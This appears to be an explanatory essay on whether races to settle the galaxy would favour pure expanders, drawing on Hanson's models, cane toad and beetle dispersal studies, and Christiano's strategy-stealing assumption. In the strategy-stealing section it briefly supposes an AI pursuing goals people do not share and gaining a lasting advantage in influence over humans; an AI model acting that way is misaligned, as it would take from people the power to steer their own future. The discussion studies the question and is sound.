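Hanson also suggests that a very intense race could select for extreme cooperation. Colonists along one path of settlement, which he calls a thread, would agree on who heads for which oasis and work together to keep outsiders and predators away. They would then waste fewer seeds on occupied oases, and the best-run threads would slowly gain a larger share of the front. Hanson does not derive this from his equations. If he is right, the most successful colonists would be loyal to their neighbours in the thread and hostile mainly to outsiders.

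### Who would live in the settled galaxy

Nearly all of a settled galaxy lies behind the leading edge, and Hanson has described that region in two different ways. In 1998 he assumed that colonists who fell behind would keep their ancestors' preferences. They would leave for the front as soon as they could, abandoning resources that could not support fast growth. In a summary he wrote that March, he predicted "large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds".

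Hanson thought this might explain why the sky looks so unused. A survey of 230 nearby sun-like stars had found no sign that anyone was capturing even 1 per cent of their light. In his model, a wave of alien settlers could have passed through long ago and left a quiet region with a few untouched oases like ours. He acknowledged that the sky is not puzzling if star systems hardly ever produce such settlers.

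The 2008 chapter also describes how some colonies might launch their seeds with a little capital left, and a few colonists might give up the race and stay. Even if this happened at only a few oases, those who stayed could rebuild and send seeds to the abandoned oases around them, and the whole region would soon be well developed. If Hanson is right about the resources conquest would take, nobody who arrived later could profitably remove them.

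Staying behind in this way would barely slow a lineage in the race. If each colony in the example above keeps enough capital for one seed and launches 1,023 instead of 1,024, its lineage is less than two light years behind after 100,000 years. Selection against the habit is therefore very weak.

The galaxy would therefore belong to whoever the colonists at the front happened to leave behind. Suppose two lineages are equally common at the front, but one leaves settlers at every tenth oasis and the other at every hundredth. The first has ten times as many starting points, and could end up with about 90 per cent of the region without being faster or more ambitious. Hanson thinks strategies for staying behind could be "somewhat arbitrary" and depend on unpredictable details of how colonists' behaviour is encoded.

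This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's prediction about most of the galaxy. The most ambitious would hold the frontier, but no frontier would remain in the galaxy once settlement reached the far edge. The people who filled the space behind it would be related to the racers and might share their values, but they would descend from the ones who stopped racing. Competition could begin again as each region became crowded, and might then reward hard work. Hanson mentions that such local selection could eventually matter but does not analyse it.

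A slower wave of colonists with different preferences might follow and use the oases that the first wave had rejected. Hanson calculates that a second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would cover about half as much volume in the same time. In a galaxy of limited size, the slower wave would eventually reach the far side too. He calls his neglect of such waves perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

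Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5 per cent chance that the model's assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. Even if they did, as many as 95 per cent could be living quite differently, so the estimate gives little support to a claim about most of the galaxy. Hanson also offers the model as a simple baseline for comparing other scenarios, and it is better suited to that use.

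### Cane toads in Australia

Fast spreaders can also collect at the front of an expanding animal population. In 1935, people brought cane toads from Hawai'i to north-eastern Australia to control insect pests in sugar cane. The toads spread across the tropics, and *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (Phillips, Brown and colleagues, 2006) described how their ability to disperse had improved over the generations. *Constructing an Invasion Machine* (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016) put the front's advance at about 15 kilometres a year at first and about 60 kilometres a year eight decades later.

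Shine, Brown and Phillips call the mechanism spatial sorting in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time* (2011). In each generation, only the toads that travel farthest reach the front. They mate mostly with one another there, so their offspring inherit speed from both parents, and the fastest of those offspring move ahead again. Ordinary natural selection can add to the effect, because the first toads to arrive have more food and fewer competitors.

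The evidence from individual animals is strong. Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)*, combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. As the invasion crossed tropical Australia, the average distance a toad moved in a day rose from about 20 metres to about 200. Toads in French Guiana, where the species is native, moved little, which suggests that the Australian toads at the front became faster. Breeding studies showed that their offspring inherited the tendency to move farther. The toads apparently first lost the habit of returning to the same daytime shelter, and later began to travel farther each night.

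But the same species did not speed up everywhere. The southern front in Australia still advances at less than 10 kilometres a year, probably because of cold nights. In Hawai'i the toads had little empty land ahead of them, and dry ground made long journeys dangerous. A front favours speed only if there is a long stretch of suitable territory beyond it. Hanson's equations assume that oases are spread evenly through space, but real stars and dust clouds are spread less evenly, so speed could be less of an advantage in some parts of the galaxy, as it was in Hawai'i.

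The toads also show that speed can have drawbacks. Those at the front breed less often than toads in long-settled areas. Hudson, Brown and Shine (2016), in *It is lonely at the front*, mention that front and core populations also differ in immune function and in the incidence of spinal arthritis. They measured more than 3,000 wild toads and found that relative leg length first fell as the toads moved west, then rose again at the front, even though longer legs help a toad travel farther.

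### Two experiments with beetles

An invasion in the wild happens only once, and it can speed up for reasons other than evolution. Two groups of biologists therefore ran repeated beetle invasions in the laboratory. Both compared ordinary invasions with controls in which they shuffled the beetles' positions every generation. Shuffling kept the same number of beetles in each place but stopped fast ones from gathering at the front.

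Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017), in *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, let flour beetles spread along 60 rows of small boxes joined by narrow holes. In some rows, they shuffled the beetles among the boxes each generation to keep the strongest dispersers from gathering at the front. Over eight generations, the unshuffled populations spread 6 per cent faster on average. Descendants of beetles from the front dispersed 92 per cent more than descendants of beetles from the core when they had plenty of room. But their populations grew about 10 per cent more slowly than those from the shuffled rows.

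Ochocki and Miller (2017) let bean beetles spread along rows of linked Petri dishes in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*. They ran nine invasions with shuffling and nine without. After ten generations, the unshuffled invasions had spread 8.9 per cent farther on average, and the beetles from their fronts had evolved to disperse farther. Unlike the flour beetles, these beetles reproduced as well as the controls.

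The average gain in speed was small in both experiments, but the invasions became less predictable. The variance in distance almost doubled among the flour beetles, and the variance in speed was 41 times as large among the bean beetles. The two slowest bean-beetle invasions were both unshuffled. The suspected cause is gene surfing. Only a few animals start each new settlement, so a trait they happen to carry can become common at the front even if it is harmful. This could also explain the slower growth of the flour beetles, since Weiss-Lehman and colleagues found little sign that individual populations had traded fertility for speed.

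Expansion need not produce a rapacious frontier, either. Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, also saw dispersal increase in small laboratory landscapes, but populations were denser at the margins than in the core. They suggest that better dispersers fed more prudently and so left more food uneaten. Hanson's colonists consume an oasis quickly because fast growth supplies the resources for their next flight. If the equipment for fast travel slowed growth, colonists might have to trade some travel speed for growth, or some growth for speed.

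### A frontier in Quebec

Moreau, Bhérer and colleagues (2011), in *Deep Human Genealogies Reveal a Selective Advantage*, reconstructed the family trees of more than a million people in a region of Quebec that settlers colonised between 1686 and 1960. Most of the region's present population descends from people who lived on or near the moving front. Women there had about 20 per cent higher effective fertility (the number of children who went on to marry) than women in the core. *Evolution during human colonizations* (2011), a research institute's report on the study, adds that they married about a year earlier and had 15 per cent more children.

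The researchers attribute the difference mainly to land. Couples on the front could find a farm and marry young, whereas little good land was left in the core. Life at a frontier can therefore strongly affect who leaves descendants, but this is not evidence that the settlers were more ambitious or aggressive than the people behind them, or that the front moved faster over time.

Fertility ran in families on the front but not in the core, so selection could have acted on it at the front. The anthropologist Van Arsdale, in *Better to be on the leading edge*, doubts that the effect would be as large among people with scarcer resources, such as hunter-gatherers. The same doubt applies to Hanson's colonists, who convert an entire oasis into seeds and on average have only one successful successor, whereas the families in Quebec used their free land to raise more children.

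### Where the comparison with animals fails

Unlike toads and beetles, digital beings do not have to mate. Ochocki and Miller point out that when organisms reproduce asexually, the fastest lineage will probably dominate the front. An earlier experiment with asexually reproducing plants found that evolution made invasions more alike. A lineage of copied minds should behave more like those plants than like the beetles, and reliable copying would keep it from accumulating harmful errors. The beetle results may therefore understate how consistently the fastest lineage would win among digital beings. But that lineage would also carry its other traits to the front, including those unrelated to speed.

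Planning makes a bigger difference. The toads could not plan to spread faster, so their species needed decades of sorting to speed up. Digital beings could calculate the best strategy before leaving home. Hanson notes that, given enough generations, even one or two colonists who wanted to win at any cost could make behaviour near the front close to optimal.

Planning also makes behaviour a poorer guide to character. Most cane toads travel fast only in certain conditions, and those at the tropical front do so almost whenever conditions allow. A digital being that wanted a particular star could travel for thousands of years as fast as one that valued expansion for its own sake, then stop when it arrived. An observer at the front could not tell the two apart while they travelled.

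The toads also had much more room to improve than Hanson's colonists would. The toads' daily movement increased about tenfold because their ancestors were nowhere near the limits of what a toad can do. The colonists start the long race with mature technology that nearly everyone shares, and all face the same speed limit, so even a lineage that cared only about winning might have little left to improve.

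## How large a lead the pure expanders would gain

Pure expanders, which some writers call locusts, value growth and taking resources for their own sake. They would be the beings best suited to a race for empty stars. But even if they won every race, they might win by so little that beings with other aims would still hold much of the galaxy.

### Two neighbours with different aims

In one thought experiment, two advanced civilisations that are close neighbours in an otherwise empty universe start settling other stars at about the same time. One wants to fill its star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The other wants only to spread as fast as it can, and its systems contain little happiness or a great deal of misery. If the second civilisation took nearly everything, almost nothing good would come of the expansion. If the two split everything evenly and wasted nothing, the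 outcome could be half as good as if the first had taken it all.

The argument for an even split is that the happy civilisation could send its craft at almost full speed to the most distant places within reach, and only then start building good lives. Unlike their rivals, its craft would have to carry an instruction to build those lives. But every craft already needs an AI, a map of the sky and a huge store of technical knowledge, so the instruction might add only a billionth to its data. Engines, factories and shielding could weigh far more than the data, so the loss of speed might be one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light years, the happy civilisation would then be a hundredth of a light year behind. Chance events such as collisions with dust would affect its progress much more.

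In an endless universe, even this handicap would eventually be decisive, because the faster civilisation would surround the slower one and take everything beyond it. In our universe, though, the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has to stop after some billions of light years. The temptation to waste resources also fades as space fills up, because few empty systems are left to win and the happy civilisation has no reason to burn the last ones it reaches.

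Published estimates support the guess about weight. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could settle other galaxies with self-copying machines of about 30 grams, and gives the storage density of DNA as roughly 9 × 10^20 bits per gram. At that density, if the instructions for a happy society filled a terabyte, they would weigh about nine billionths of a gram. For a craft launched at 99 per cent of light speed with a fixed amount of energy, the extra mass would reduce its speed by about five trillionths, delaying it by about 16 seconds over 100,000 light years. Adding 1,000 scanned human minds at 100 terabytes each would increase the delay to about 19 days.

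Spending energy on happy lives before the launch could cause a longer delay, especially if the self-copying machines being launched are heavy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a swarm of solar collectors around the sun could power launches of small machines at 99 per cent of light speed to every reachable galaxy in about 2 hours and 20 minutes. A civilisation that reserved half its power for its citizens would take twice as long. But if each machine weighed 500 tonnes, their upper estimate, the launches would take 4,390 years at full power, and reserving half the power would add another 4,390 years.

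### What a little more speed is worth

Suppose two craft leave for a star 100,000 light years away, one at 0.98 of light speed and the other at 0.99. The faster one arrives after 101,010 years, about 1,030 years before the slower one. It has about 1.5 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram, given by (γ − 1)c², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). If both must also carry fuel to stop, the ratio rises to about 2.1, even with perfect rockets.

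Further increases in speed take more energy and save less time. A craft at 0.999 of light speed would make the journey 910 years faster than one at 0.99, but would need 3.5 times the kinetic energy. Going even faster could save no more than about another 100 years, because light takes 100,000 years to make the journey.

An early departure can be worth more than this expensive speed. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives a rule for when it pays to delay a launch by d years to get a faster craft:

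L × (1/v1 − 1/v2) > d

If a craft could leave now at 0.98 of light speed or wait a year and leave at 0.99, waiting would get it there sooner only if the destination were more than 97 light years away. Each extra year of head start lets the slower craft be first to stars another 97 light years out. A civilisation that left at the slower speed about 1,040 years before a neighbour 10 light years away left at the faster one would be first to reach every star within 100,000 light years of that neighbour.

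Without a head start, the slower civilisation does badly. If the first to arrive keeps a system, a craft that comes a thousand years late gets nothing, and neither does one that comes a minute late. Suppose the neighbours start at the same moment, 10 light years apart, and send craft straight to every star. The slower one gets the stars it can reach first, which fill a sphere around its home with this radius:

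R = D × v1 × v2 / (v1² − v2²)

Here D is the distance between the two homes, v1 is the faster speed and v2 is the slower. At 0.99 and 0.98 of light speed, the radius is about 490 light years, and the faster civilisation takes the rest of the galaxy. If the speeds differ by one part in a trillion, the radius is 5 trillion light years, so the border is almost flat across the whole reachable universe and the two get equal halves. The even split in the thought experiment therefore requires a speed difference far smaller than 1 per cent.

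Physical limits on speed could keep the lead small. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a fusion-powered craft would need a starting mass of about 13,600 kilograms to bring a 30-gram machine to rest from 80 per cent of light speed, and more than a trillion kilograms from 99 per cent. If fusion were the best engine available, pure expanders would struggle to go much faster than anyone else. Sandberg adds that collisions with dust and gas also limit speed. Once both sides reach the limit, neither has an advantage, and each may launch craft that will probably fail, hoping that one survives and arrives first.

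Sandberg finds that, below the limit, the richer side wins if each can see what the other is doing, because it can send the same craft to the same targets and use its extra resources to make them faster. In his model, pure expanders would therefore win only if they were richer or willing to use a larger share of their resources.

### When both sides share a frontier

If craft can make only short flights and cannot stop in a rival's territory, the two civilisations advance side by side. The faster one spreads sideways along the front as well as outwards.

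Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*, derived the shape of the boundary between two such populations. In the time it takes the slower side to move outwards by a small distance dr, the faster side must cover a longer, slanting path along the boundary:

dr / v2 = √(dr² + (r dφ)²) / v1

Here r is the distance from the centre and φ is the angle through which the boundary has turned. The solution is a spiral:

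φ = √((v1/v2)² − 1) × ln(r/r0)

The constant r0 is the distance at which the two sides begin to share the front. The derivation assumes only that both advance at constant speeds and that neither can enter ground the other holds. Korolev and colleagues tested it on baker's yeast, with a normal strain and a mutant that grew faster because it lacked a mating system that slows growth. Once the colonies were growing steadily, spirals of this form fitted the boundaries between the strains very closely.

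If civilisations advance at 0.99 and 0.98 of light speed, each boundary between them turns about 76 degrees around the centre between 10 and 100,000 light years out. The faster side moves outwards only 0.01 of light speed faster than its rival, but its boundary moves sideways at √(v1² − v2²), or 0.14 of light speed. The boundary turns about 19 degrees with each tenfold increase in distance, so it turns as far between 10 and 100 light years as between 10,000 and 100,000.

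The table compares the two ways of travelling on a flat disc with a radius of 100,000 light years. For direct flights, the homes are 10 light years apart and both sides launch at the same time. For the shared front, each side holds half of it at 10 light years.

| Speeds (fraction of light speed) | Slower craft's delay at 100,000 light years | Slower side's share, direct flights | Slower side's share, shared front |
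|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 1,031 years | 0.002% | 10% |
| 0.99 and 0.989 | 102 years | 0.2% | 38% |
| 0.99 and 0.9899 | 10 years | 25% | 46% |
| One part in a trillion apart | 3 seconds | 50% | 50% |

If both sides have equal starts, the slower side does better when they expand along a shared front than when craft fly directly to their targets. On a shared front, the slower side's territory blocks its rival from reaching the stars behind it, but a craft on a direct flight can pass over that territory and claim those stars.

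A head start helps the slower side much more with direct flights than on a shared front. With direct flights, the slower craft, at 0.98 of light speed, can claim the whole disc if it leaves about 1,040 years early. On a shared front, even if the slower side leaves early enough to hold all but a thin sliver of the front at 10 light years, the faster side can still widen that sliver into 40 per cent of the disc. To prevent this, the slower side would have to surround its rival completely before the race began.

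When the gap in speed is larger, the faster lineage soon encloses the slower one. In the earlier short-hop example, the two lineages advanced at 0.286 and 0.258 of light speed (before rounding) because one chose shorter flights. If each held half of a front 1,000 light years from the centre, the faster one would enclose the slower one by the time the front was about 27,000 light years out. Pure expanders could gain this much only if their rivals kept advancing more slowly for the whole race.

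### Going there directly

Armstrong and Sandberg think that settlers would have little reason to spread in short hops. They propose dismantling Mercury to build the swarm of solar collectors, which they estimate would take about 31 years because each new collector helps to power the mining of material for the next. Fixed launchers would then fire small craft straight at every reachable galaxy. Craft travelling at 80 per cent of light speed could reach about 760 million galaxies, and launching two at each would take about six hours of the sun's output. The machines that arrive would build their own collectors and send craft to the stars around them. Two or three generations of craft could settle nearly every reachable star.

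Collisions aside, a far target differs from a near one mainly in the longer wait between speeding up and slowing down. Stopping along the way takes time, and Armstrong and Sandberg see no need to gather more energy when one star supplies so much. They present this as an answer to Hanson, because travelling directly takes so few generations that settlers have little time to evolve into rapid expanders that leave nothing for later use. A trait that gave a lineage 10 per cent more colonies per generation would raise the lineage's relative numbers by a third in three generations. Over the 750 generations it would take to cross a galaxy in hops of 100 light years, the trait would raise them by a factor of 10^31 if nothing else limited growth.

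Having few generations prevents pure expanders from evolving along the way, but it doesn't stop any that exist at the start. Direct flight would even help them if they launched first or had slightly faster craft, as the table shows.

Armstrong and Sandberg regard their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable part of the proposal. If large dust particles were ten times as common as they assume, even travel beyond our local group of galaxies would be difficult. Space inside a galaxy is much dustier than space between galaxies, so they allow that craft might have to start from staging points a few thousand parsecs outside our galaxy (a parsec is about 3.3 light years). Craft that stayed inside the galaxy could fly more slowly, which would reduce the danger from dust.

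Others reply that a craft flying directly, switched off for millions of years, wastes time it could use to gather matter, copy itself and improve its design. An active craft could become a broad fleet by the time it reached a galaxy, ready to take every star at once, whereas an inactive craft would arrive at one star and have to launch a second wave. Suppose the inactive craft reaches the centre of a galaxy 10,000 years before the fleet arrives. Its second wave can have travelled at most 10,000 light years by then, which covers 4 per cent of the area of a disc with a radius of 50,000 light years. The beings at the front would then be those that had stayed active throughout the journey, and selection would have had time to act on them.

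Matter floating in space is nearly at rest, so a craft moving at almost light speed would have to bring that matter up to its own speed or slow down to collect it. Both take a great deal of energy. Detours also take time, and a craft at 0.999 of light speed loses its whole advantage over one at 0.99 if its route is 0.9 per cent longer.

Stops make more sense between galaxies, where the expansion of space gradually slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes. Sandberg reports that a craft launched at half of light speed could reach 86 per cent farther if it stopped to accelerate again every billion years. The gain shrinks for faster craft, and expansion is negligible within a cluster of galaxies. Expansion is therefore a reason to stop repeatedly on the way to remote galaxies but not when crossing our own, where the reason would have to be dust, weak engines or the need to build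 up resources.

### How much a race would burn

Pure expanders could also gain an advantage by using more resources in the race than anyone else would. Hanson's phrase "burning the cosmic commons" suggests that a race would destroy most of the galaxy's resources, but his papers do not estimate what fraction the settlers would lose. People have recently disagreed over whether burning more resources would bring a greater advantage.

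Those who expect little waste point out that a civilisation can launch an enormous number of very fast craft with a small fraction of its resources. Sandberg considers settlers who make craft out of a fraction f of their mass and turn the rest into energy with perfect efficiency, which gives a top speed of c√(1 − f²). Turning 90 per cent of the mass into energy gives 99.5 per cent of light speed, and turning 99 per cent gives 99.995 per cent. Settlers who use 99 per cent have a tenth as many craft, which cross 100,000 light years only about 500 years sooner.

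Stars also release their energy slowly. Settlers who used all the sun's light during a 100,000-year race would consume about a hundred-thousandth of what it emits over 10 billion years. Most of a galaxy's stars lie behind the frontier for most of the race, and by the time anyone has harvested their energy, the leading craft may be too far ahead to benefit.

Others doubt that the losses would stay so small. A difference of five hundred years can still decide who gets a star, so civilisations would still be tempted to put resources into speed even as the returns fall. Once more speed stopped being useful, a civilisation could use its resources for more spacecraft or armed escorts. It might also release a star's energy much faster than the star does, for example by feeding the star's matter to small black holes, which give off energy as radiation. Colonies far behind the first wave could then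 rejoin the race if direct flights had a limited range and unclaimed systems remained within that range.

A simple model illustrates the worry. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns part of its holdings, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to what they burn. If the first player burns a and the second burns b, the first ends up with:

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

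The first player stops when burning a little more would win only as much as it burns, which happens when b/(a + b)² = 1. The second faces the same problem, so each burns a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what it owns. Each ends up with three quarters of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if both had agreed to burn nothing. By the same calculation, ten equal players would burn 90 per cent of the first galaxy.

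These losses come from the rule that doubling one's effort relative to the other player's doubles one's odds. If doubling it improved the odds by only 7 per cent, the two players would burn 5 per cent of the first galaxy instead of half. Nobody knows which loss is closer to the truth for a race between stars. A hard limit on speed would push the loss towards 5 per cent, while battles over newly reached systems would push it towards half.

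Suppose that one player in the model is a pure expander that values its old territory only half as much as new territory, and the other values both equally. Under the original rule, the expander burns 89 per cent of its half of the first galaxy and wins two thirds of the second. Its rival burns 44 per cent of its own half and wins the remaining third. The expander ends with 0.72 of a galaxy and its rival with 0.61, which is about 46 per cent of what is left.

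## Whether other goals can use the winning strategy

The pure expander in that last model finished ahead because it burned more of its old territory than its rival was willing to, though the rival could have burned just as much. If beings with other goals can do whatever pure expanders do, selection may leave the goals of the galaxy's inhabitants much as they were at the start.

### Expanding now and spending later

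The happy civilisation in the earlier thought experiment put off building good lives until its craft had arrived. Waiting can also help because investments compound. Suppose a being wants to fill star systems with music. Its holdings grow by 1 per cent a year if it invests everything, and by 0.9 per cent if it spends a tenth of the gain on music. After 1,000 years, it has about 22,000 times its starting holdings if it invested everything, or about 8,100 times if it spent steadily, having also spent about 900 times its starting holdings on music. Waiting therefore gives it more than twice as much to spend in total, which serves its goal better if it does not mind how late the music comes.

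A being that expands first and spends its resources on other goals later acts just as a pure expander would until it starts spending, so selection cannot favour one over the other before then. If every far-sighted being follows the best strategy for expansion, they all expand equally fast and the mix of goals stays the same.

Evolution on Earth has not worked this way. Animals follow appetites and fears rather than distant aims, and parents cannot choose their children's values. Human organisations have a similar problem, since a charity that grows to do more good has to hire staff, who bring their own aims. Digital beings might not face either obstacle, because they could plan far ahead and copy their goals.

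Paul Christiano, who researches how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, drew a hopeful conclusion from this in 2013. Neil Crawford's *Should we expect the future to be good?* (2024) reconstructs his argument: the people who care most about the distant future will have the most influence over it (in Christiano's words, "What natural selection selects for is patience"), and their values are mostly decent, so the future will probably be good.

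Crawford replies that fanatics can be patient too. He uses the replicator equation to follow three groups. People who care about the distant future and have good values start at 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.8. Everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. The well-meaning group grows to just over 20 per cent of the population and then shrinks, while the fanatics keep gaining. If the same rates continue for 20 steps, the well-meaning group falls back to about 1 per cent.

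The result depends on the fanatics keeping their lead throughout, which Crawford himself calls rather implausible. A goal that supports steady growth can beat one that inspires only occasional bursts. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and otherwise spread at only 0.8. The well-meaning group always spreads at 1.5 and eventually outnumbers them, even though some fanatical group is always spreading faster.

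### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano later named the central idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If an AI uses some strategy to influence the long-run future in pursuit of goals people do not share, he assumes that a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that would give the group about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence it can later use for whatever it wants. The same assumption can apply to any two digital beings with different goals.

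The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second, because an extra mark is never a disadvantage. Both players would then win, which is impossible. Christiano's version is looser and involves copying a rival's methods rather than taking anything from the rival.

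The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's 2017 post *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which Christiano builds on. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a prize of fixed size. If the rules also treat everyone alike, a large group can protect its share by copying its opponents' strategy. Imagine 100 equally strong players, of whom one wants paperclips and 99 want happy lives. If each of the 99 adopts the paperclip player's strategy, every player can expect a hundredth of the prize, so on average 99 per cent of it goes to happy lives.

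A minority has no such guarantee. Taylor considers a game in which each player picks one of many actions, and those who pick the most popular action share the prize. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, and 51 of the 100 players secretly agree on one of them. Each of the other 49 has a one in a thousand chance of picking it, and together they can expect less than 0.1% of the prize. Even if they understand exactly what the majority is doing, they may be unable to join. Beings with an unusual goal could therefore compete successfully against many separate rivals, but perhaps not against a majority that coordinates to exclude them.

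For two beings competing over a galaxy, the assumption needs at least these conditions:

- They start with similar resources and technology.
- Both can use the same resources. A being that needs one rare kind of star cannot simply copy a rival that can live anywhere.
- Each can understand the other's strategy well enough to copy it.
- Each is willing to do what the strategy requires, and to wait for its reward.
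- Each still has its original goal, or has passed it on to its successors, when the time comes to spend.

Wei Dai, commenting under Christiano's post, doubted that humans would meet several of these conditions. He argued that people care a great deal about the near future and make mistakes, and that a strategy may be too subtle for them to understand, let alone copy. Christiano had suggested counting only people's preferences about the long term. An AI that cared more about the long term might then gain a one-time advantage, but the competition would otherwise proceed as before. Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could deprive humans of much of what the universe has to offer.

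Christiano added that the assumption could also fail because some people might hand their resources to an AI with different goals when it seemed a good idea at the time. He also said he had meant it as something to assume for the sake of argument. Dai pointed out that gaining influence doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, since a group that secures its share may still use it badly.

### Whether competition keeps shaping goals

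Futurists call goals and competition "decoupled" if beings with different goals compete equally well, so that competition no longer affects which goals survive. They disagree about whether this will happen.

The argument against decoupling goals from strategy is that some goals make their owners better competitors. A being that values hard work will probably gain more than one that values pleasure. But a clever pleasure-seeker could foresee this, work as hard as its rival for as long as necessary, and enjoy itself afterwards. However, unlike a being that is content for any successor to have power, it would have to make sure that its future self, copies and successors still want pleasure, and this may take a lot of resources.

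The delay from checking depends on how often it has to happen. In the earlier short-hop example, each generation of colonists takes 350 years to advance 100 light years. If a lineage adds one year per generation to check that the next colonists share its goals, it arrives 1,000 years late at a star 100,000 light years away. With direct flights, it might need only two or three generations, and would then arrive two or three years late. Exact copying could make the checks much easier.

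Caring about successors also limits other choices. A cautious being may avoid new experiences that could change its mind, refuse to redesign itself, or make fewer copies than it could. Some of history's most influential countries founded colonies that later broke away, and a ruler who cared above all about loyalty might not have founded any.

But if a lineage ignores resemblance so completely that its successors share nothing with it, their success does not spread its traits, including its indifference to resemblance. Selection may therefore favour an intermediate amount of care about resemblance, and that amount could vary from place to place. Where resources are plentiful and unclaimed, a being may gain a lot of territory by taking risks with its successors. In a full region, the average being can have only one successor, so it has less to gain from haste and more reason to make that successor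 resemble it. If this conjecture is right, goals would change most near the leading edge of the expansion.

Some people doubt that the effort of checking successors could matter for long. An advanced civilisation that can take stars apart could use ten times as much computing as it needs to test each new design, and a disloyal successor would harm it far more than the extra computing would. Once it had learned how to build successors that share its goals, later generations could reuse the method. Others think checking might get harder as the civilisation becomes more capable, because each new mind is more complicated than the last. Even if checking eventually became easy, a long period of competition might already have changed the survivors' goals, and they would then preserve the changed goals.

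Competition can also keep shaping goals without making them all the same. How well a strategy works depends on what others do, and there may be many stable combinations of strategies. Living things today still carry inherited traits that are hundreds of millions of years old, despite fierce competition ever since. The goals of the first settlers could have a similarly lasting influence on the galaxy.

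### Why competition favours long views

Hanson thinks competition makes its participants more patient. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he separates what we want from what we must accommodate, and argues that the second matters more the further ahead we look. A person who cared only about the next 24 hours could skip work and food, make art and betray every friend, but someone planning for the next decade has to work, eat and keep friends. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably last another year but is much less likely to last for decades. A nation that wants to prosper for a century has to watch how its debts, savings, birth rates and institutions compare with those of other nations.

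He predicts that our descendants will take much longer views than we do. People give limited attention to the distant future partly because each child carries only half of a parent's genes and so gets half as much attention. A digital being that copies itself whole would not have this reason to discount its successors.

Hanson criticises people who claim to take a long view but spend their time debating what they want. He thinks most of them leave competition out of their plans because they assume someone can control it. He expects good long-term strategies to include some cooperation and the right choice of allies.

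This fits Christiano's argument well, since a patient being that wants music can outlast an impatient one that wants territory. But Hanson also predicts a change in what beings ultimately want. In *On Evolved Values*, from December 2021, he argues that with enough further evolution our descendants will probably know that they simply value having more descendants. Humans instead have a jumble of habits and desires that helped their ancestors reproduce. A being with one clear aim could plan for it better than we can in varied and changing surroundings.

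Hanson applies this to biological and artificial descendants, and to communities that reproduce as a unit. He thinks rules would not prevent it. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour beings good at gaining influence over the government. He sees no way out except to stop evolution or slow it almost to a stop, which he thinks risks a slow decay.

His argument for having a clear aim is strong when the rival has a jumble of desires, but much weaker when the rival has a different clear aim. A being that wants as many stars as possible for music can plan just as directly as one that wants as many descendants as possible. It also has to recognize that stars are useful for making music, but that takes almost no effort.

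A civilisation with another goal starts to differ from a pure expander when it begins using resources for that goal. Hanson gives the example of someone who makes the colour purple more common. If this does not help the person's other traits to spread, people who promote purple become rarer, and eventually purple does too. A civilisation that uses its stars to make music while others are still expanding could disappear in the same way. If the competition never ended, the civilisation would have to keep postponing the music or lose ground, and if it postponed the music forever, it would act the same way as a pure expander.

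The race for empty systems eventually ends, because only a limited part of the universe is within reach. After that, a patient being can spend what it owns without missing out on new territory. It still needs to keep its neighbours from taking what it has, so its plan works best where defence takes few resources.

### Two ways for good goals to lose

Competition can produce two kinds of loss, and people often confuse them. In the first kind, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries that fear each other build large arsenals, although both would prefer small ones and more money for other things. They would both gain from an agreement, even if they struggle to reach one or to trust each other.

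The second kind arises when a particular goal makes one side less able or less willing to do what wins. That side falls behind even when there is no shared waste to eliminate. The strategy-stealing assumption fails in this case, and the winning side may have no interest in an agreement.

An example with invented figures shows how the same race can involve either kind. Two civilisations own one galaxy each, and ten empty galaxies lie ahead. Each can burn 90 per cent of its home galaxy's resources to launch its craft 1 per cent faster. If only one does this, it takes all ten, because a 1 per cent lead is almost decisive with direct flights. If both or neither do this, they take five each.

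A paperclip maximizer, a stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, wants as many paperclips as possible, and a welfare maximizer wants as many happy lives as possible. Both care about how many galaxies' worth of resources they have left to use. The pure expander scores one point for each galaxy it takes and one for each galaxy's worth of resources it uses up in the race.

| Goal | Neither burns | Only this side burns | Only the rival burns | Both burn |
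|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure expander | 5 | 10.9 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Paperclip maximizer | 6 | 10.1 | 1 | 5.1 |
| Welfare maximizer | 6 | 10.1 | 1 | 5.1 |

Each side does better by burning, whatever its goal and whatever the other side does. The welfare maximizer can therefore copy the pure expander and take half of the new galaxies, but it loses most of its home galaxy by doing so and ends with 5.1 instead of 6.

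If the welfare maximizer's rival is the paperclip maximizer, both would gain from an agreement not to burn. The pure expander, however, would rather have both sides burn than neither. To compensate it for holding back, the welfare maximizer would have to let it take 5.9 of the ten new galaxies. That would leave the welfare maximizer with the other 4.1 and its own home galaxy, or 5.1 in all. It gets the same from the race, so it would gain nothing from the deal. If the expander cared even more about burning, any deal it would accept would leave the welfare maximizer worse off than the race does.

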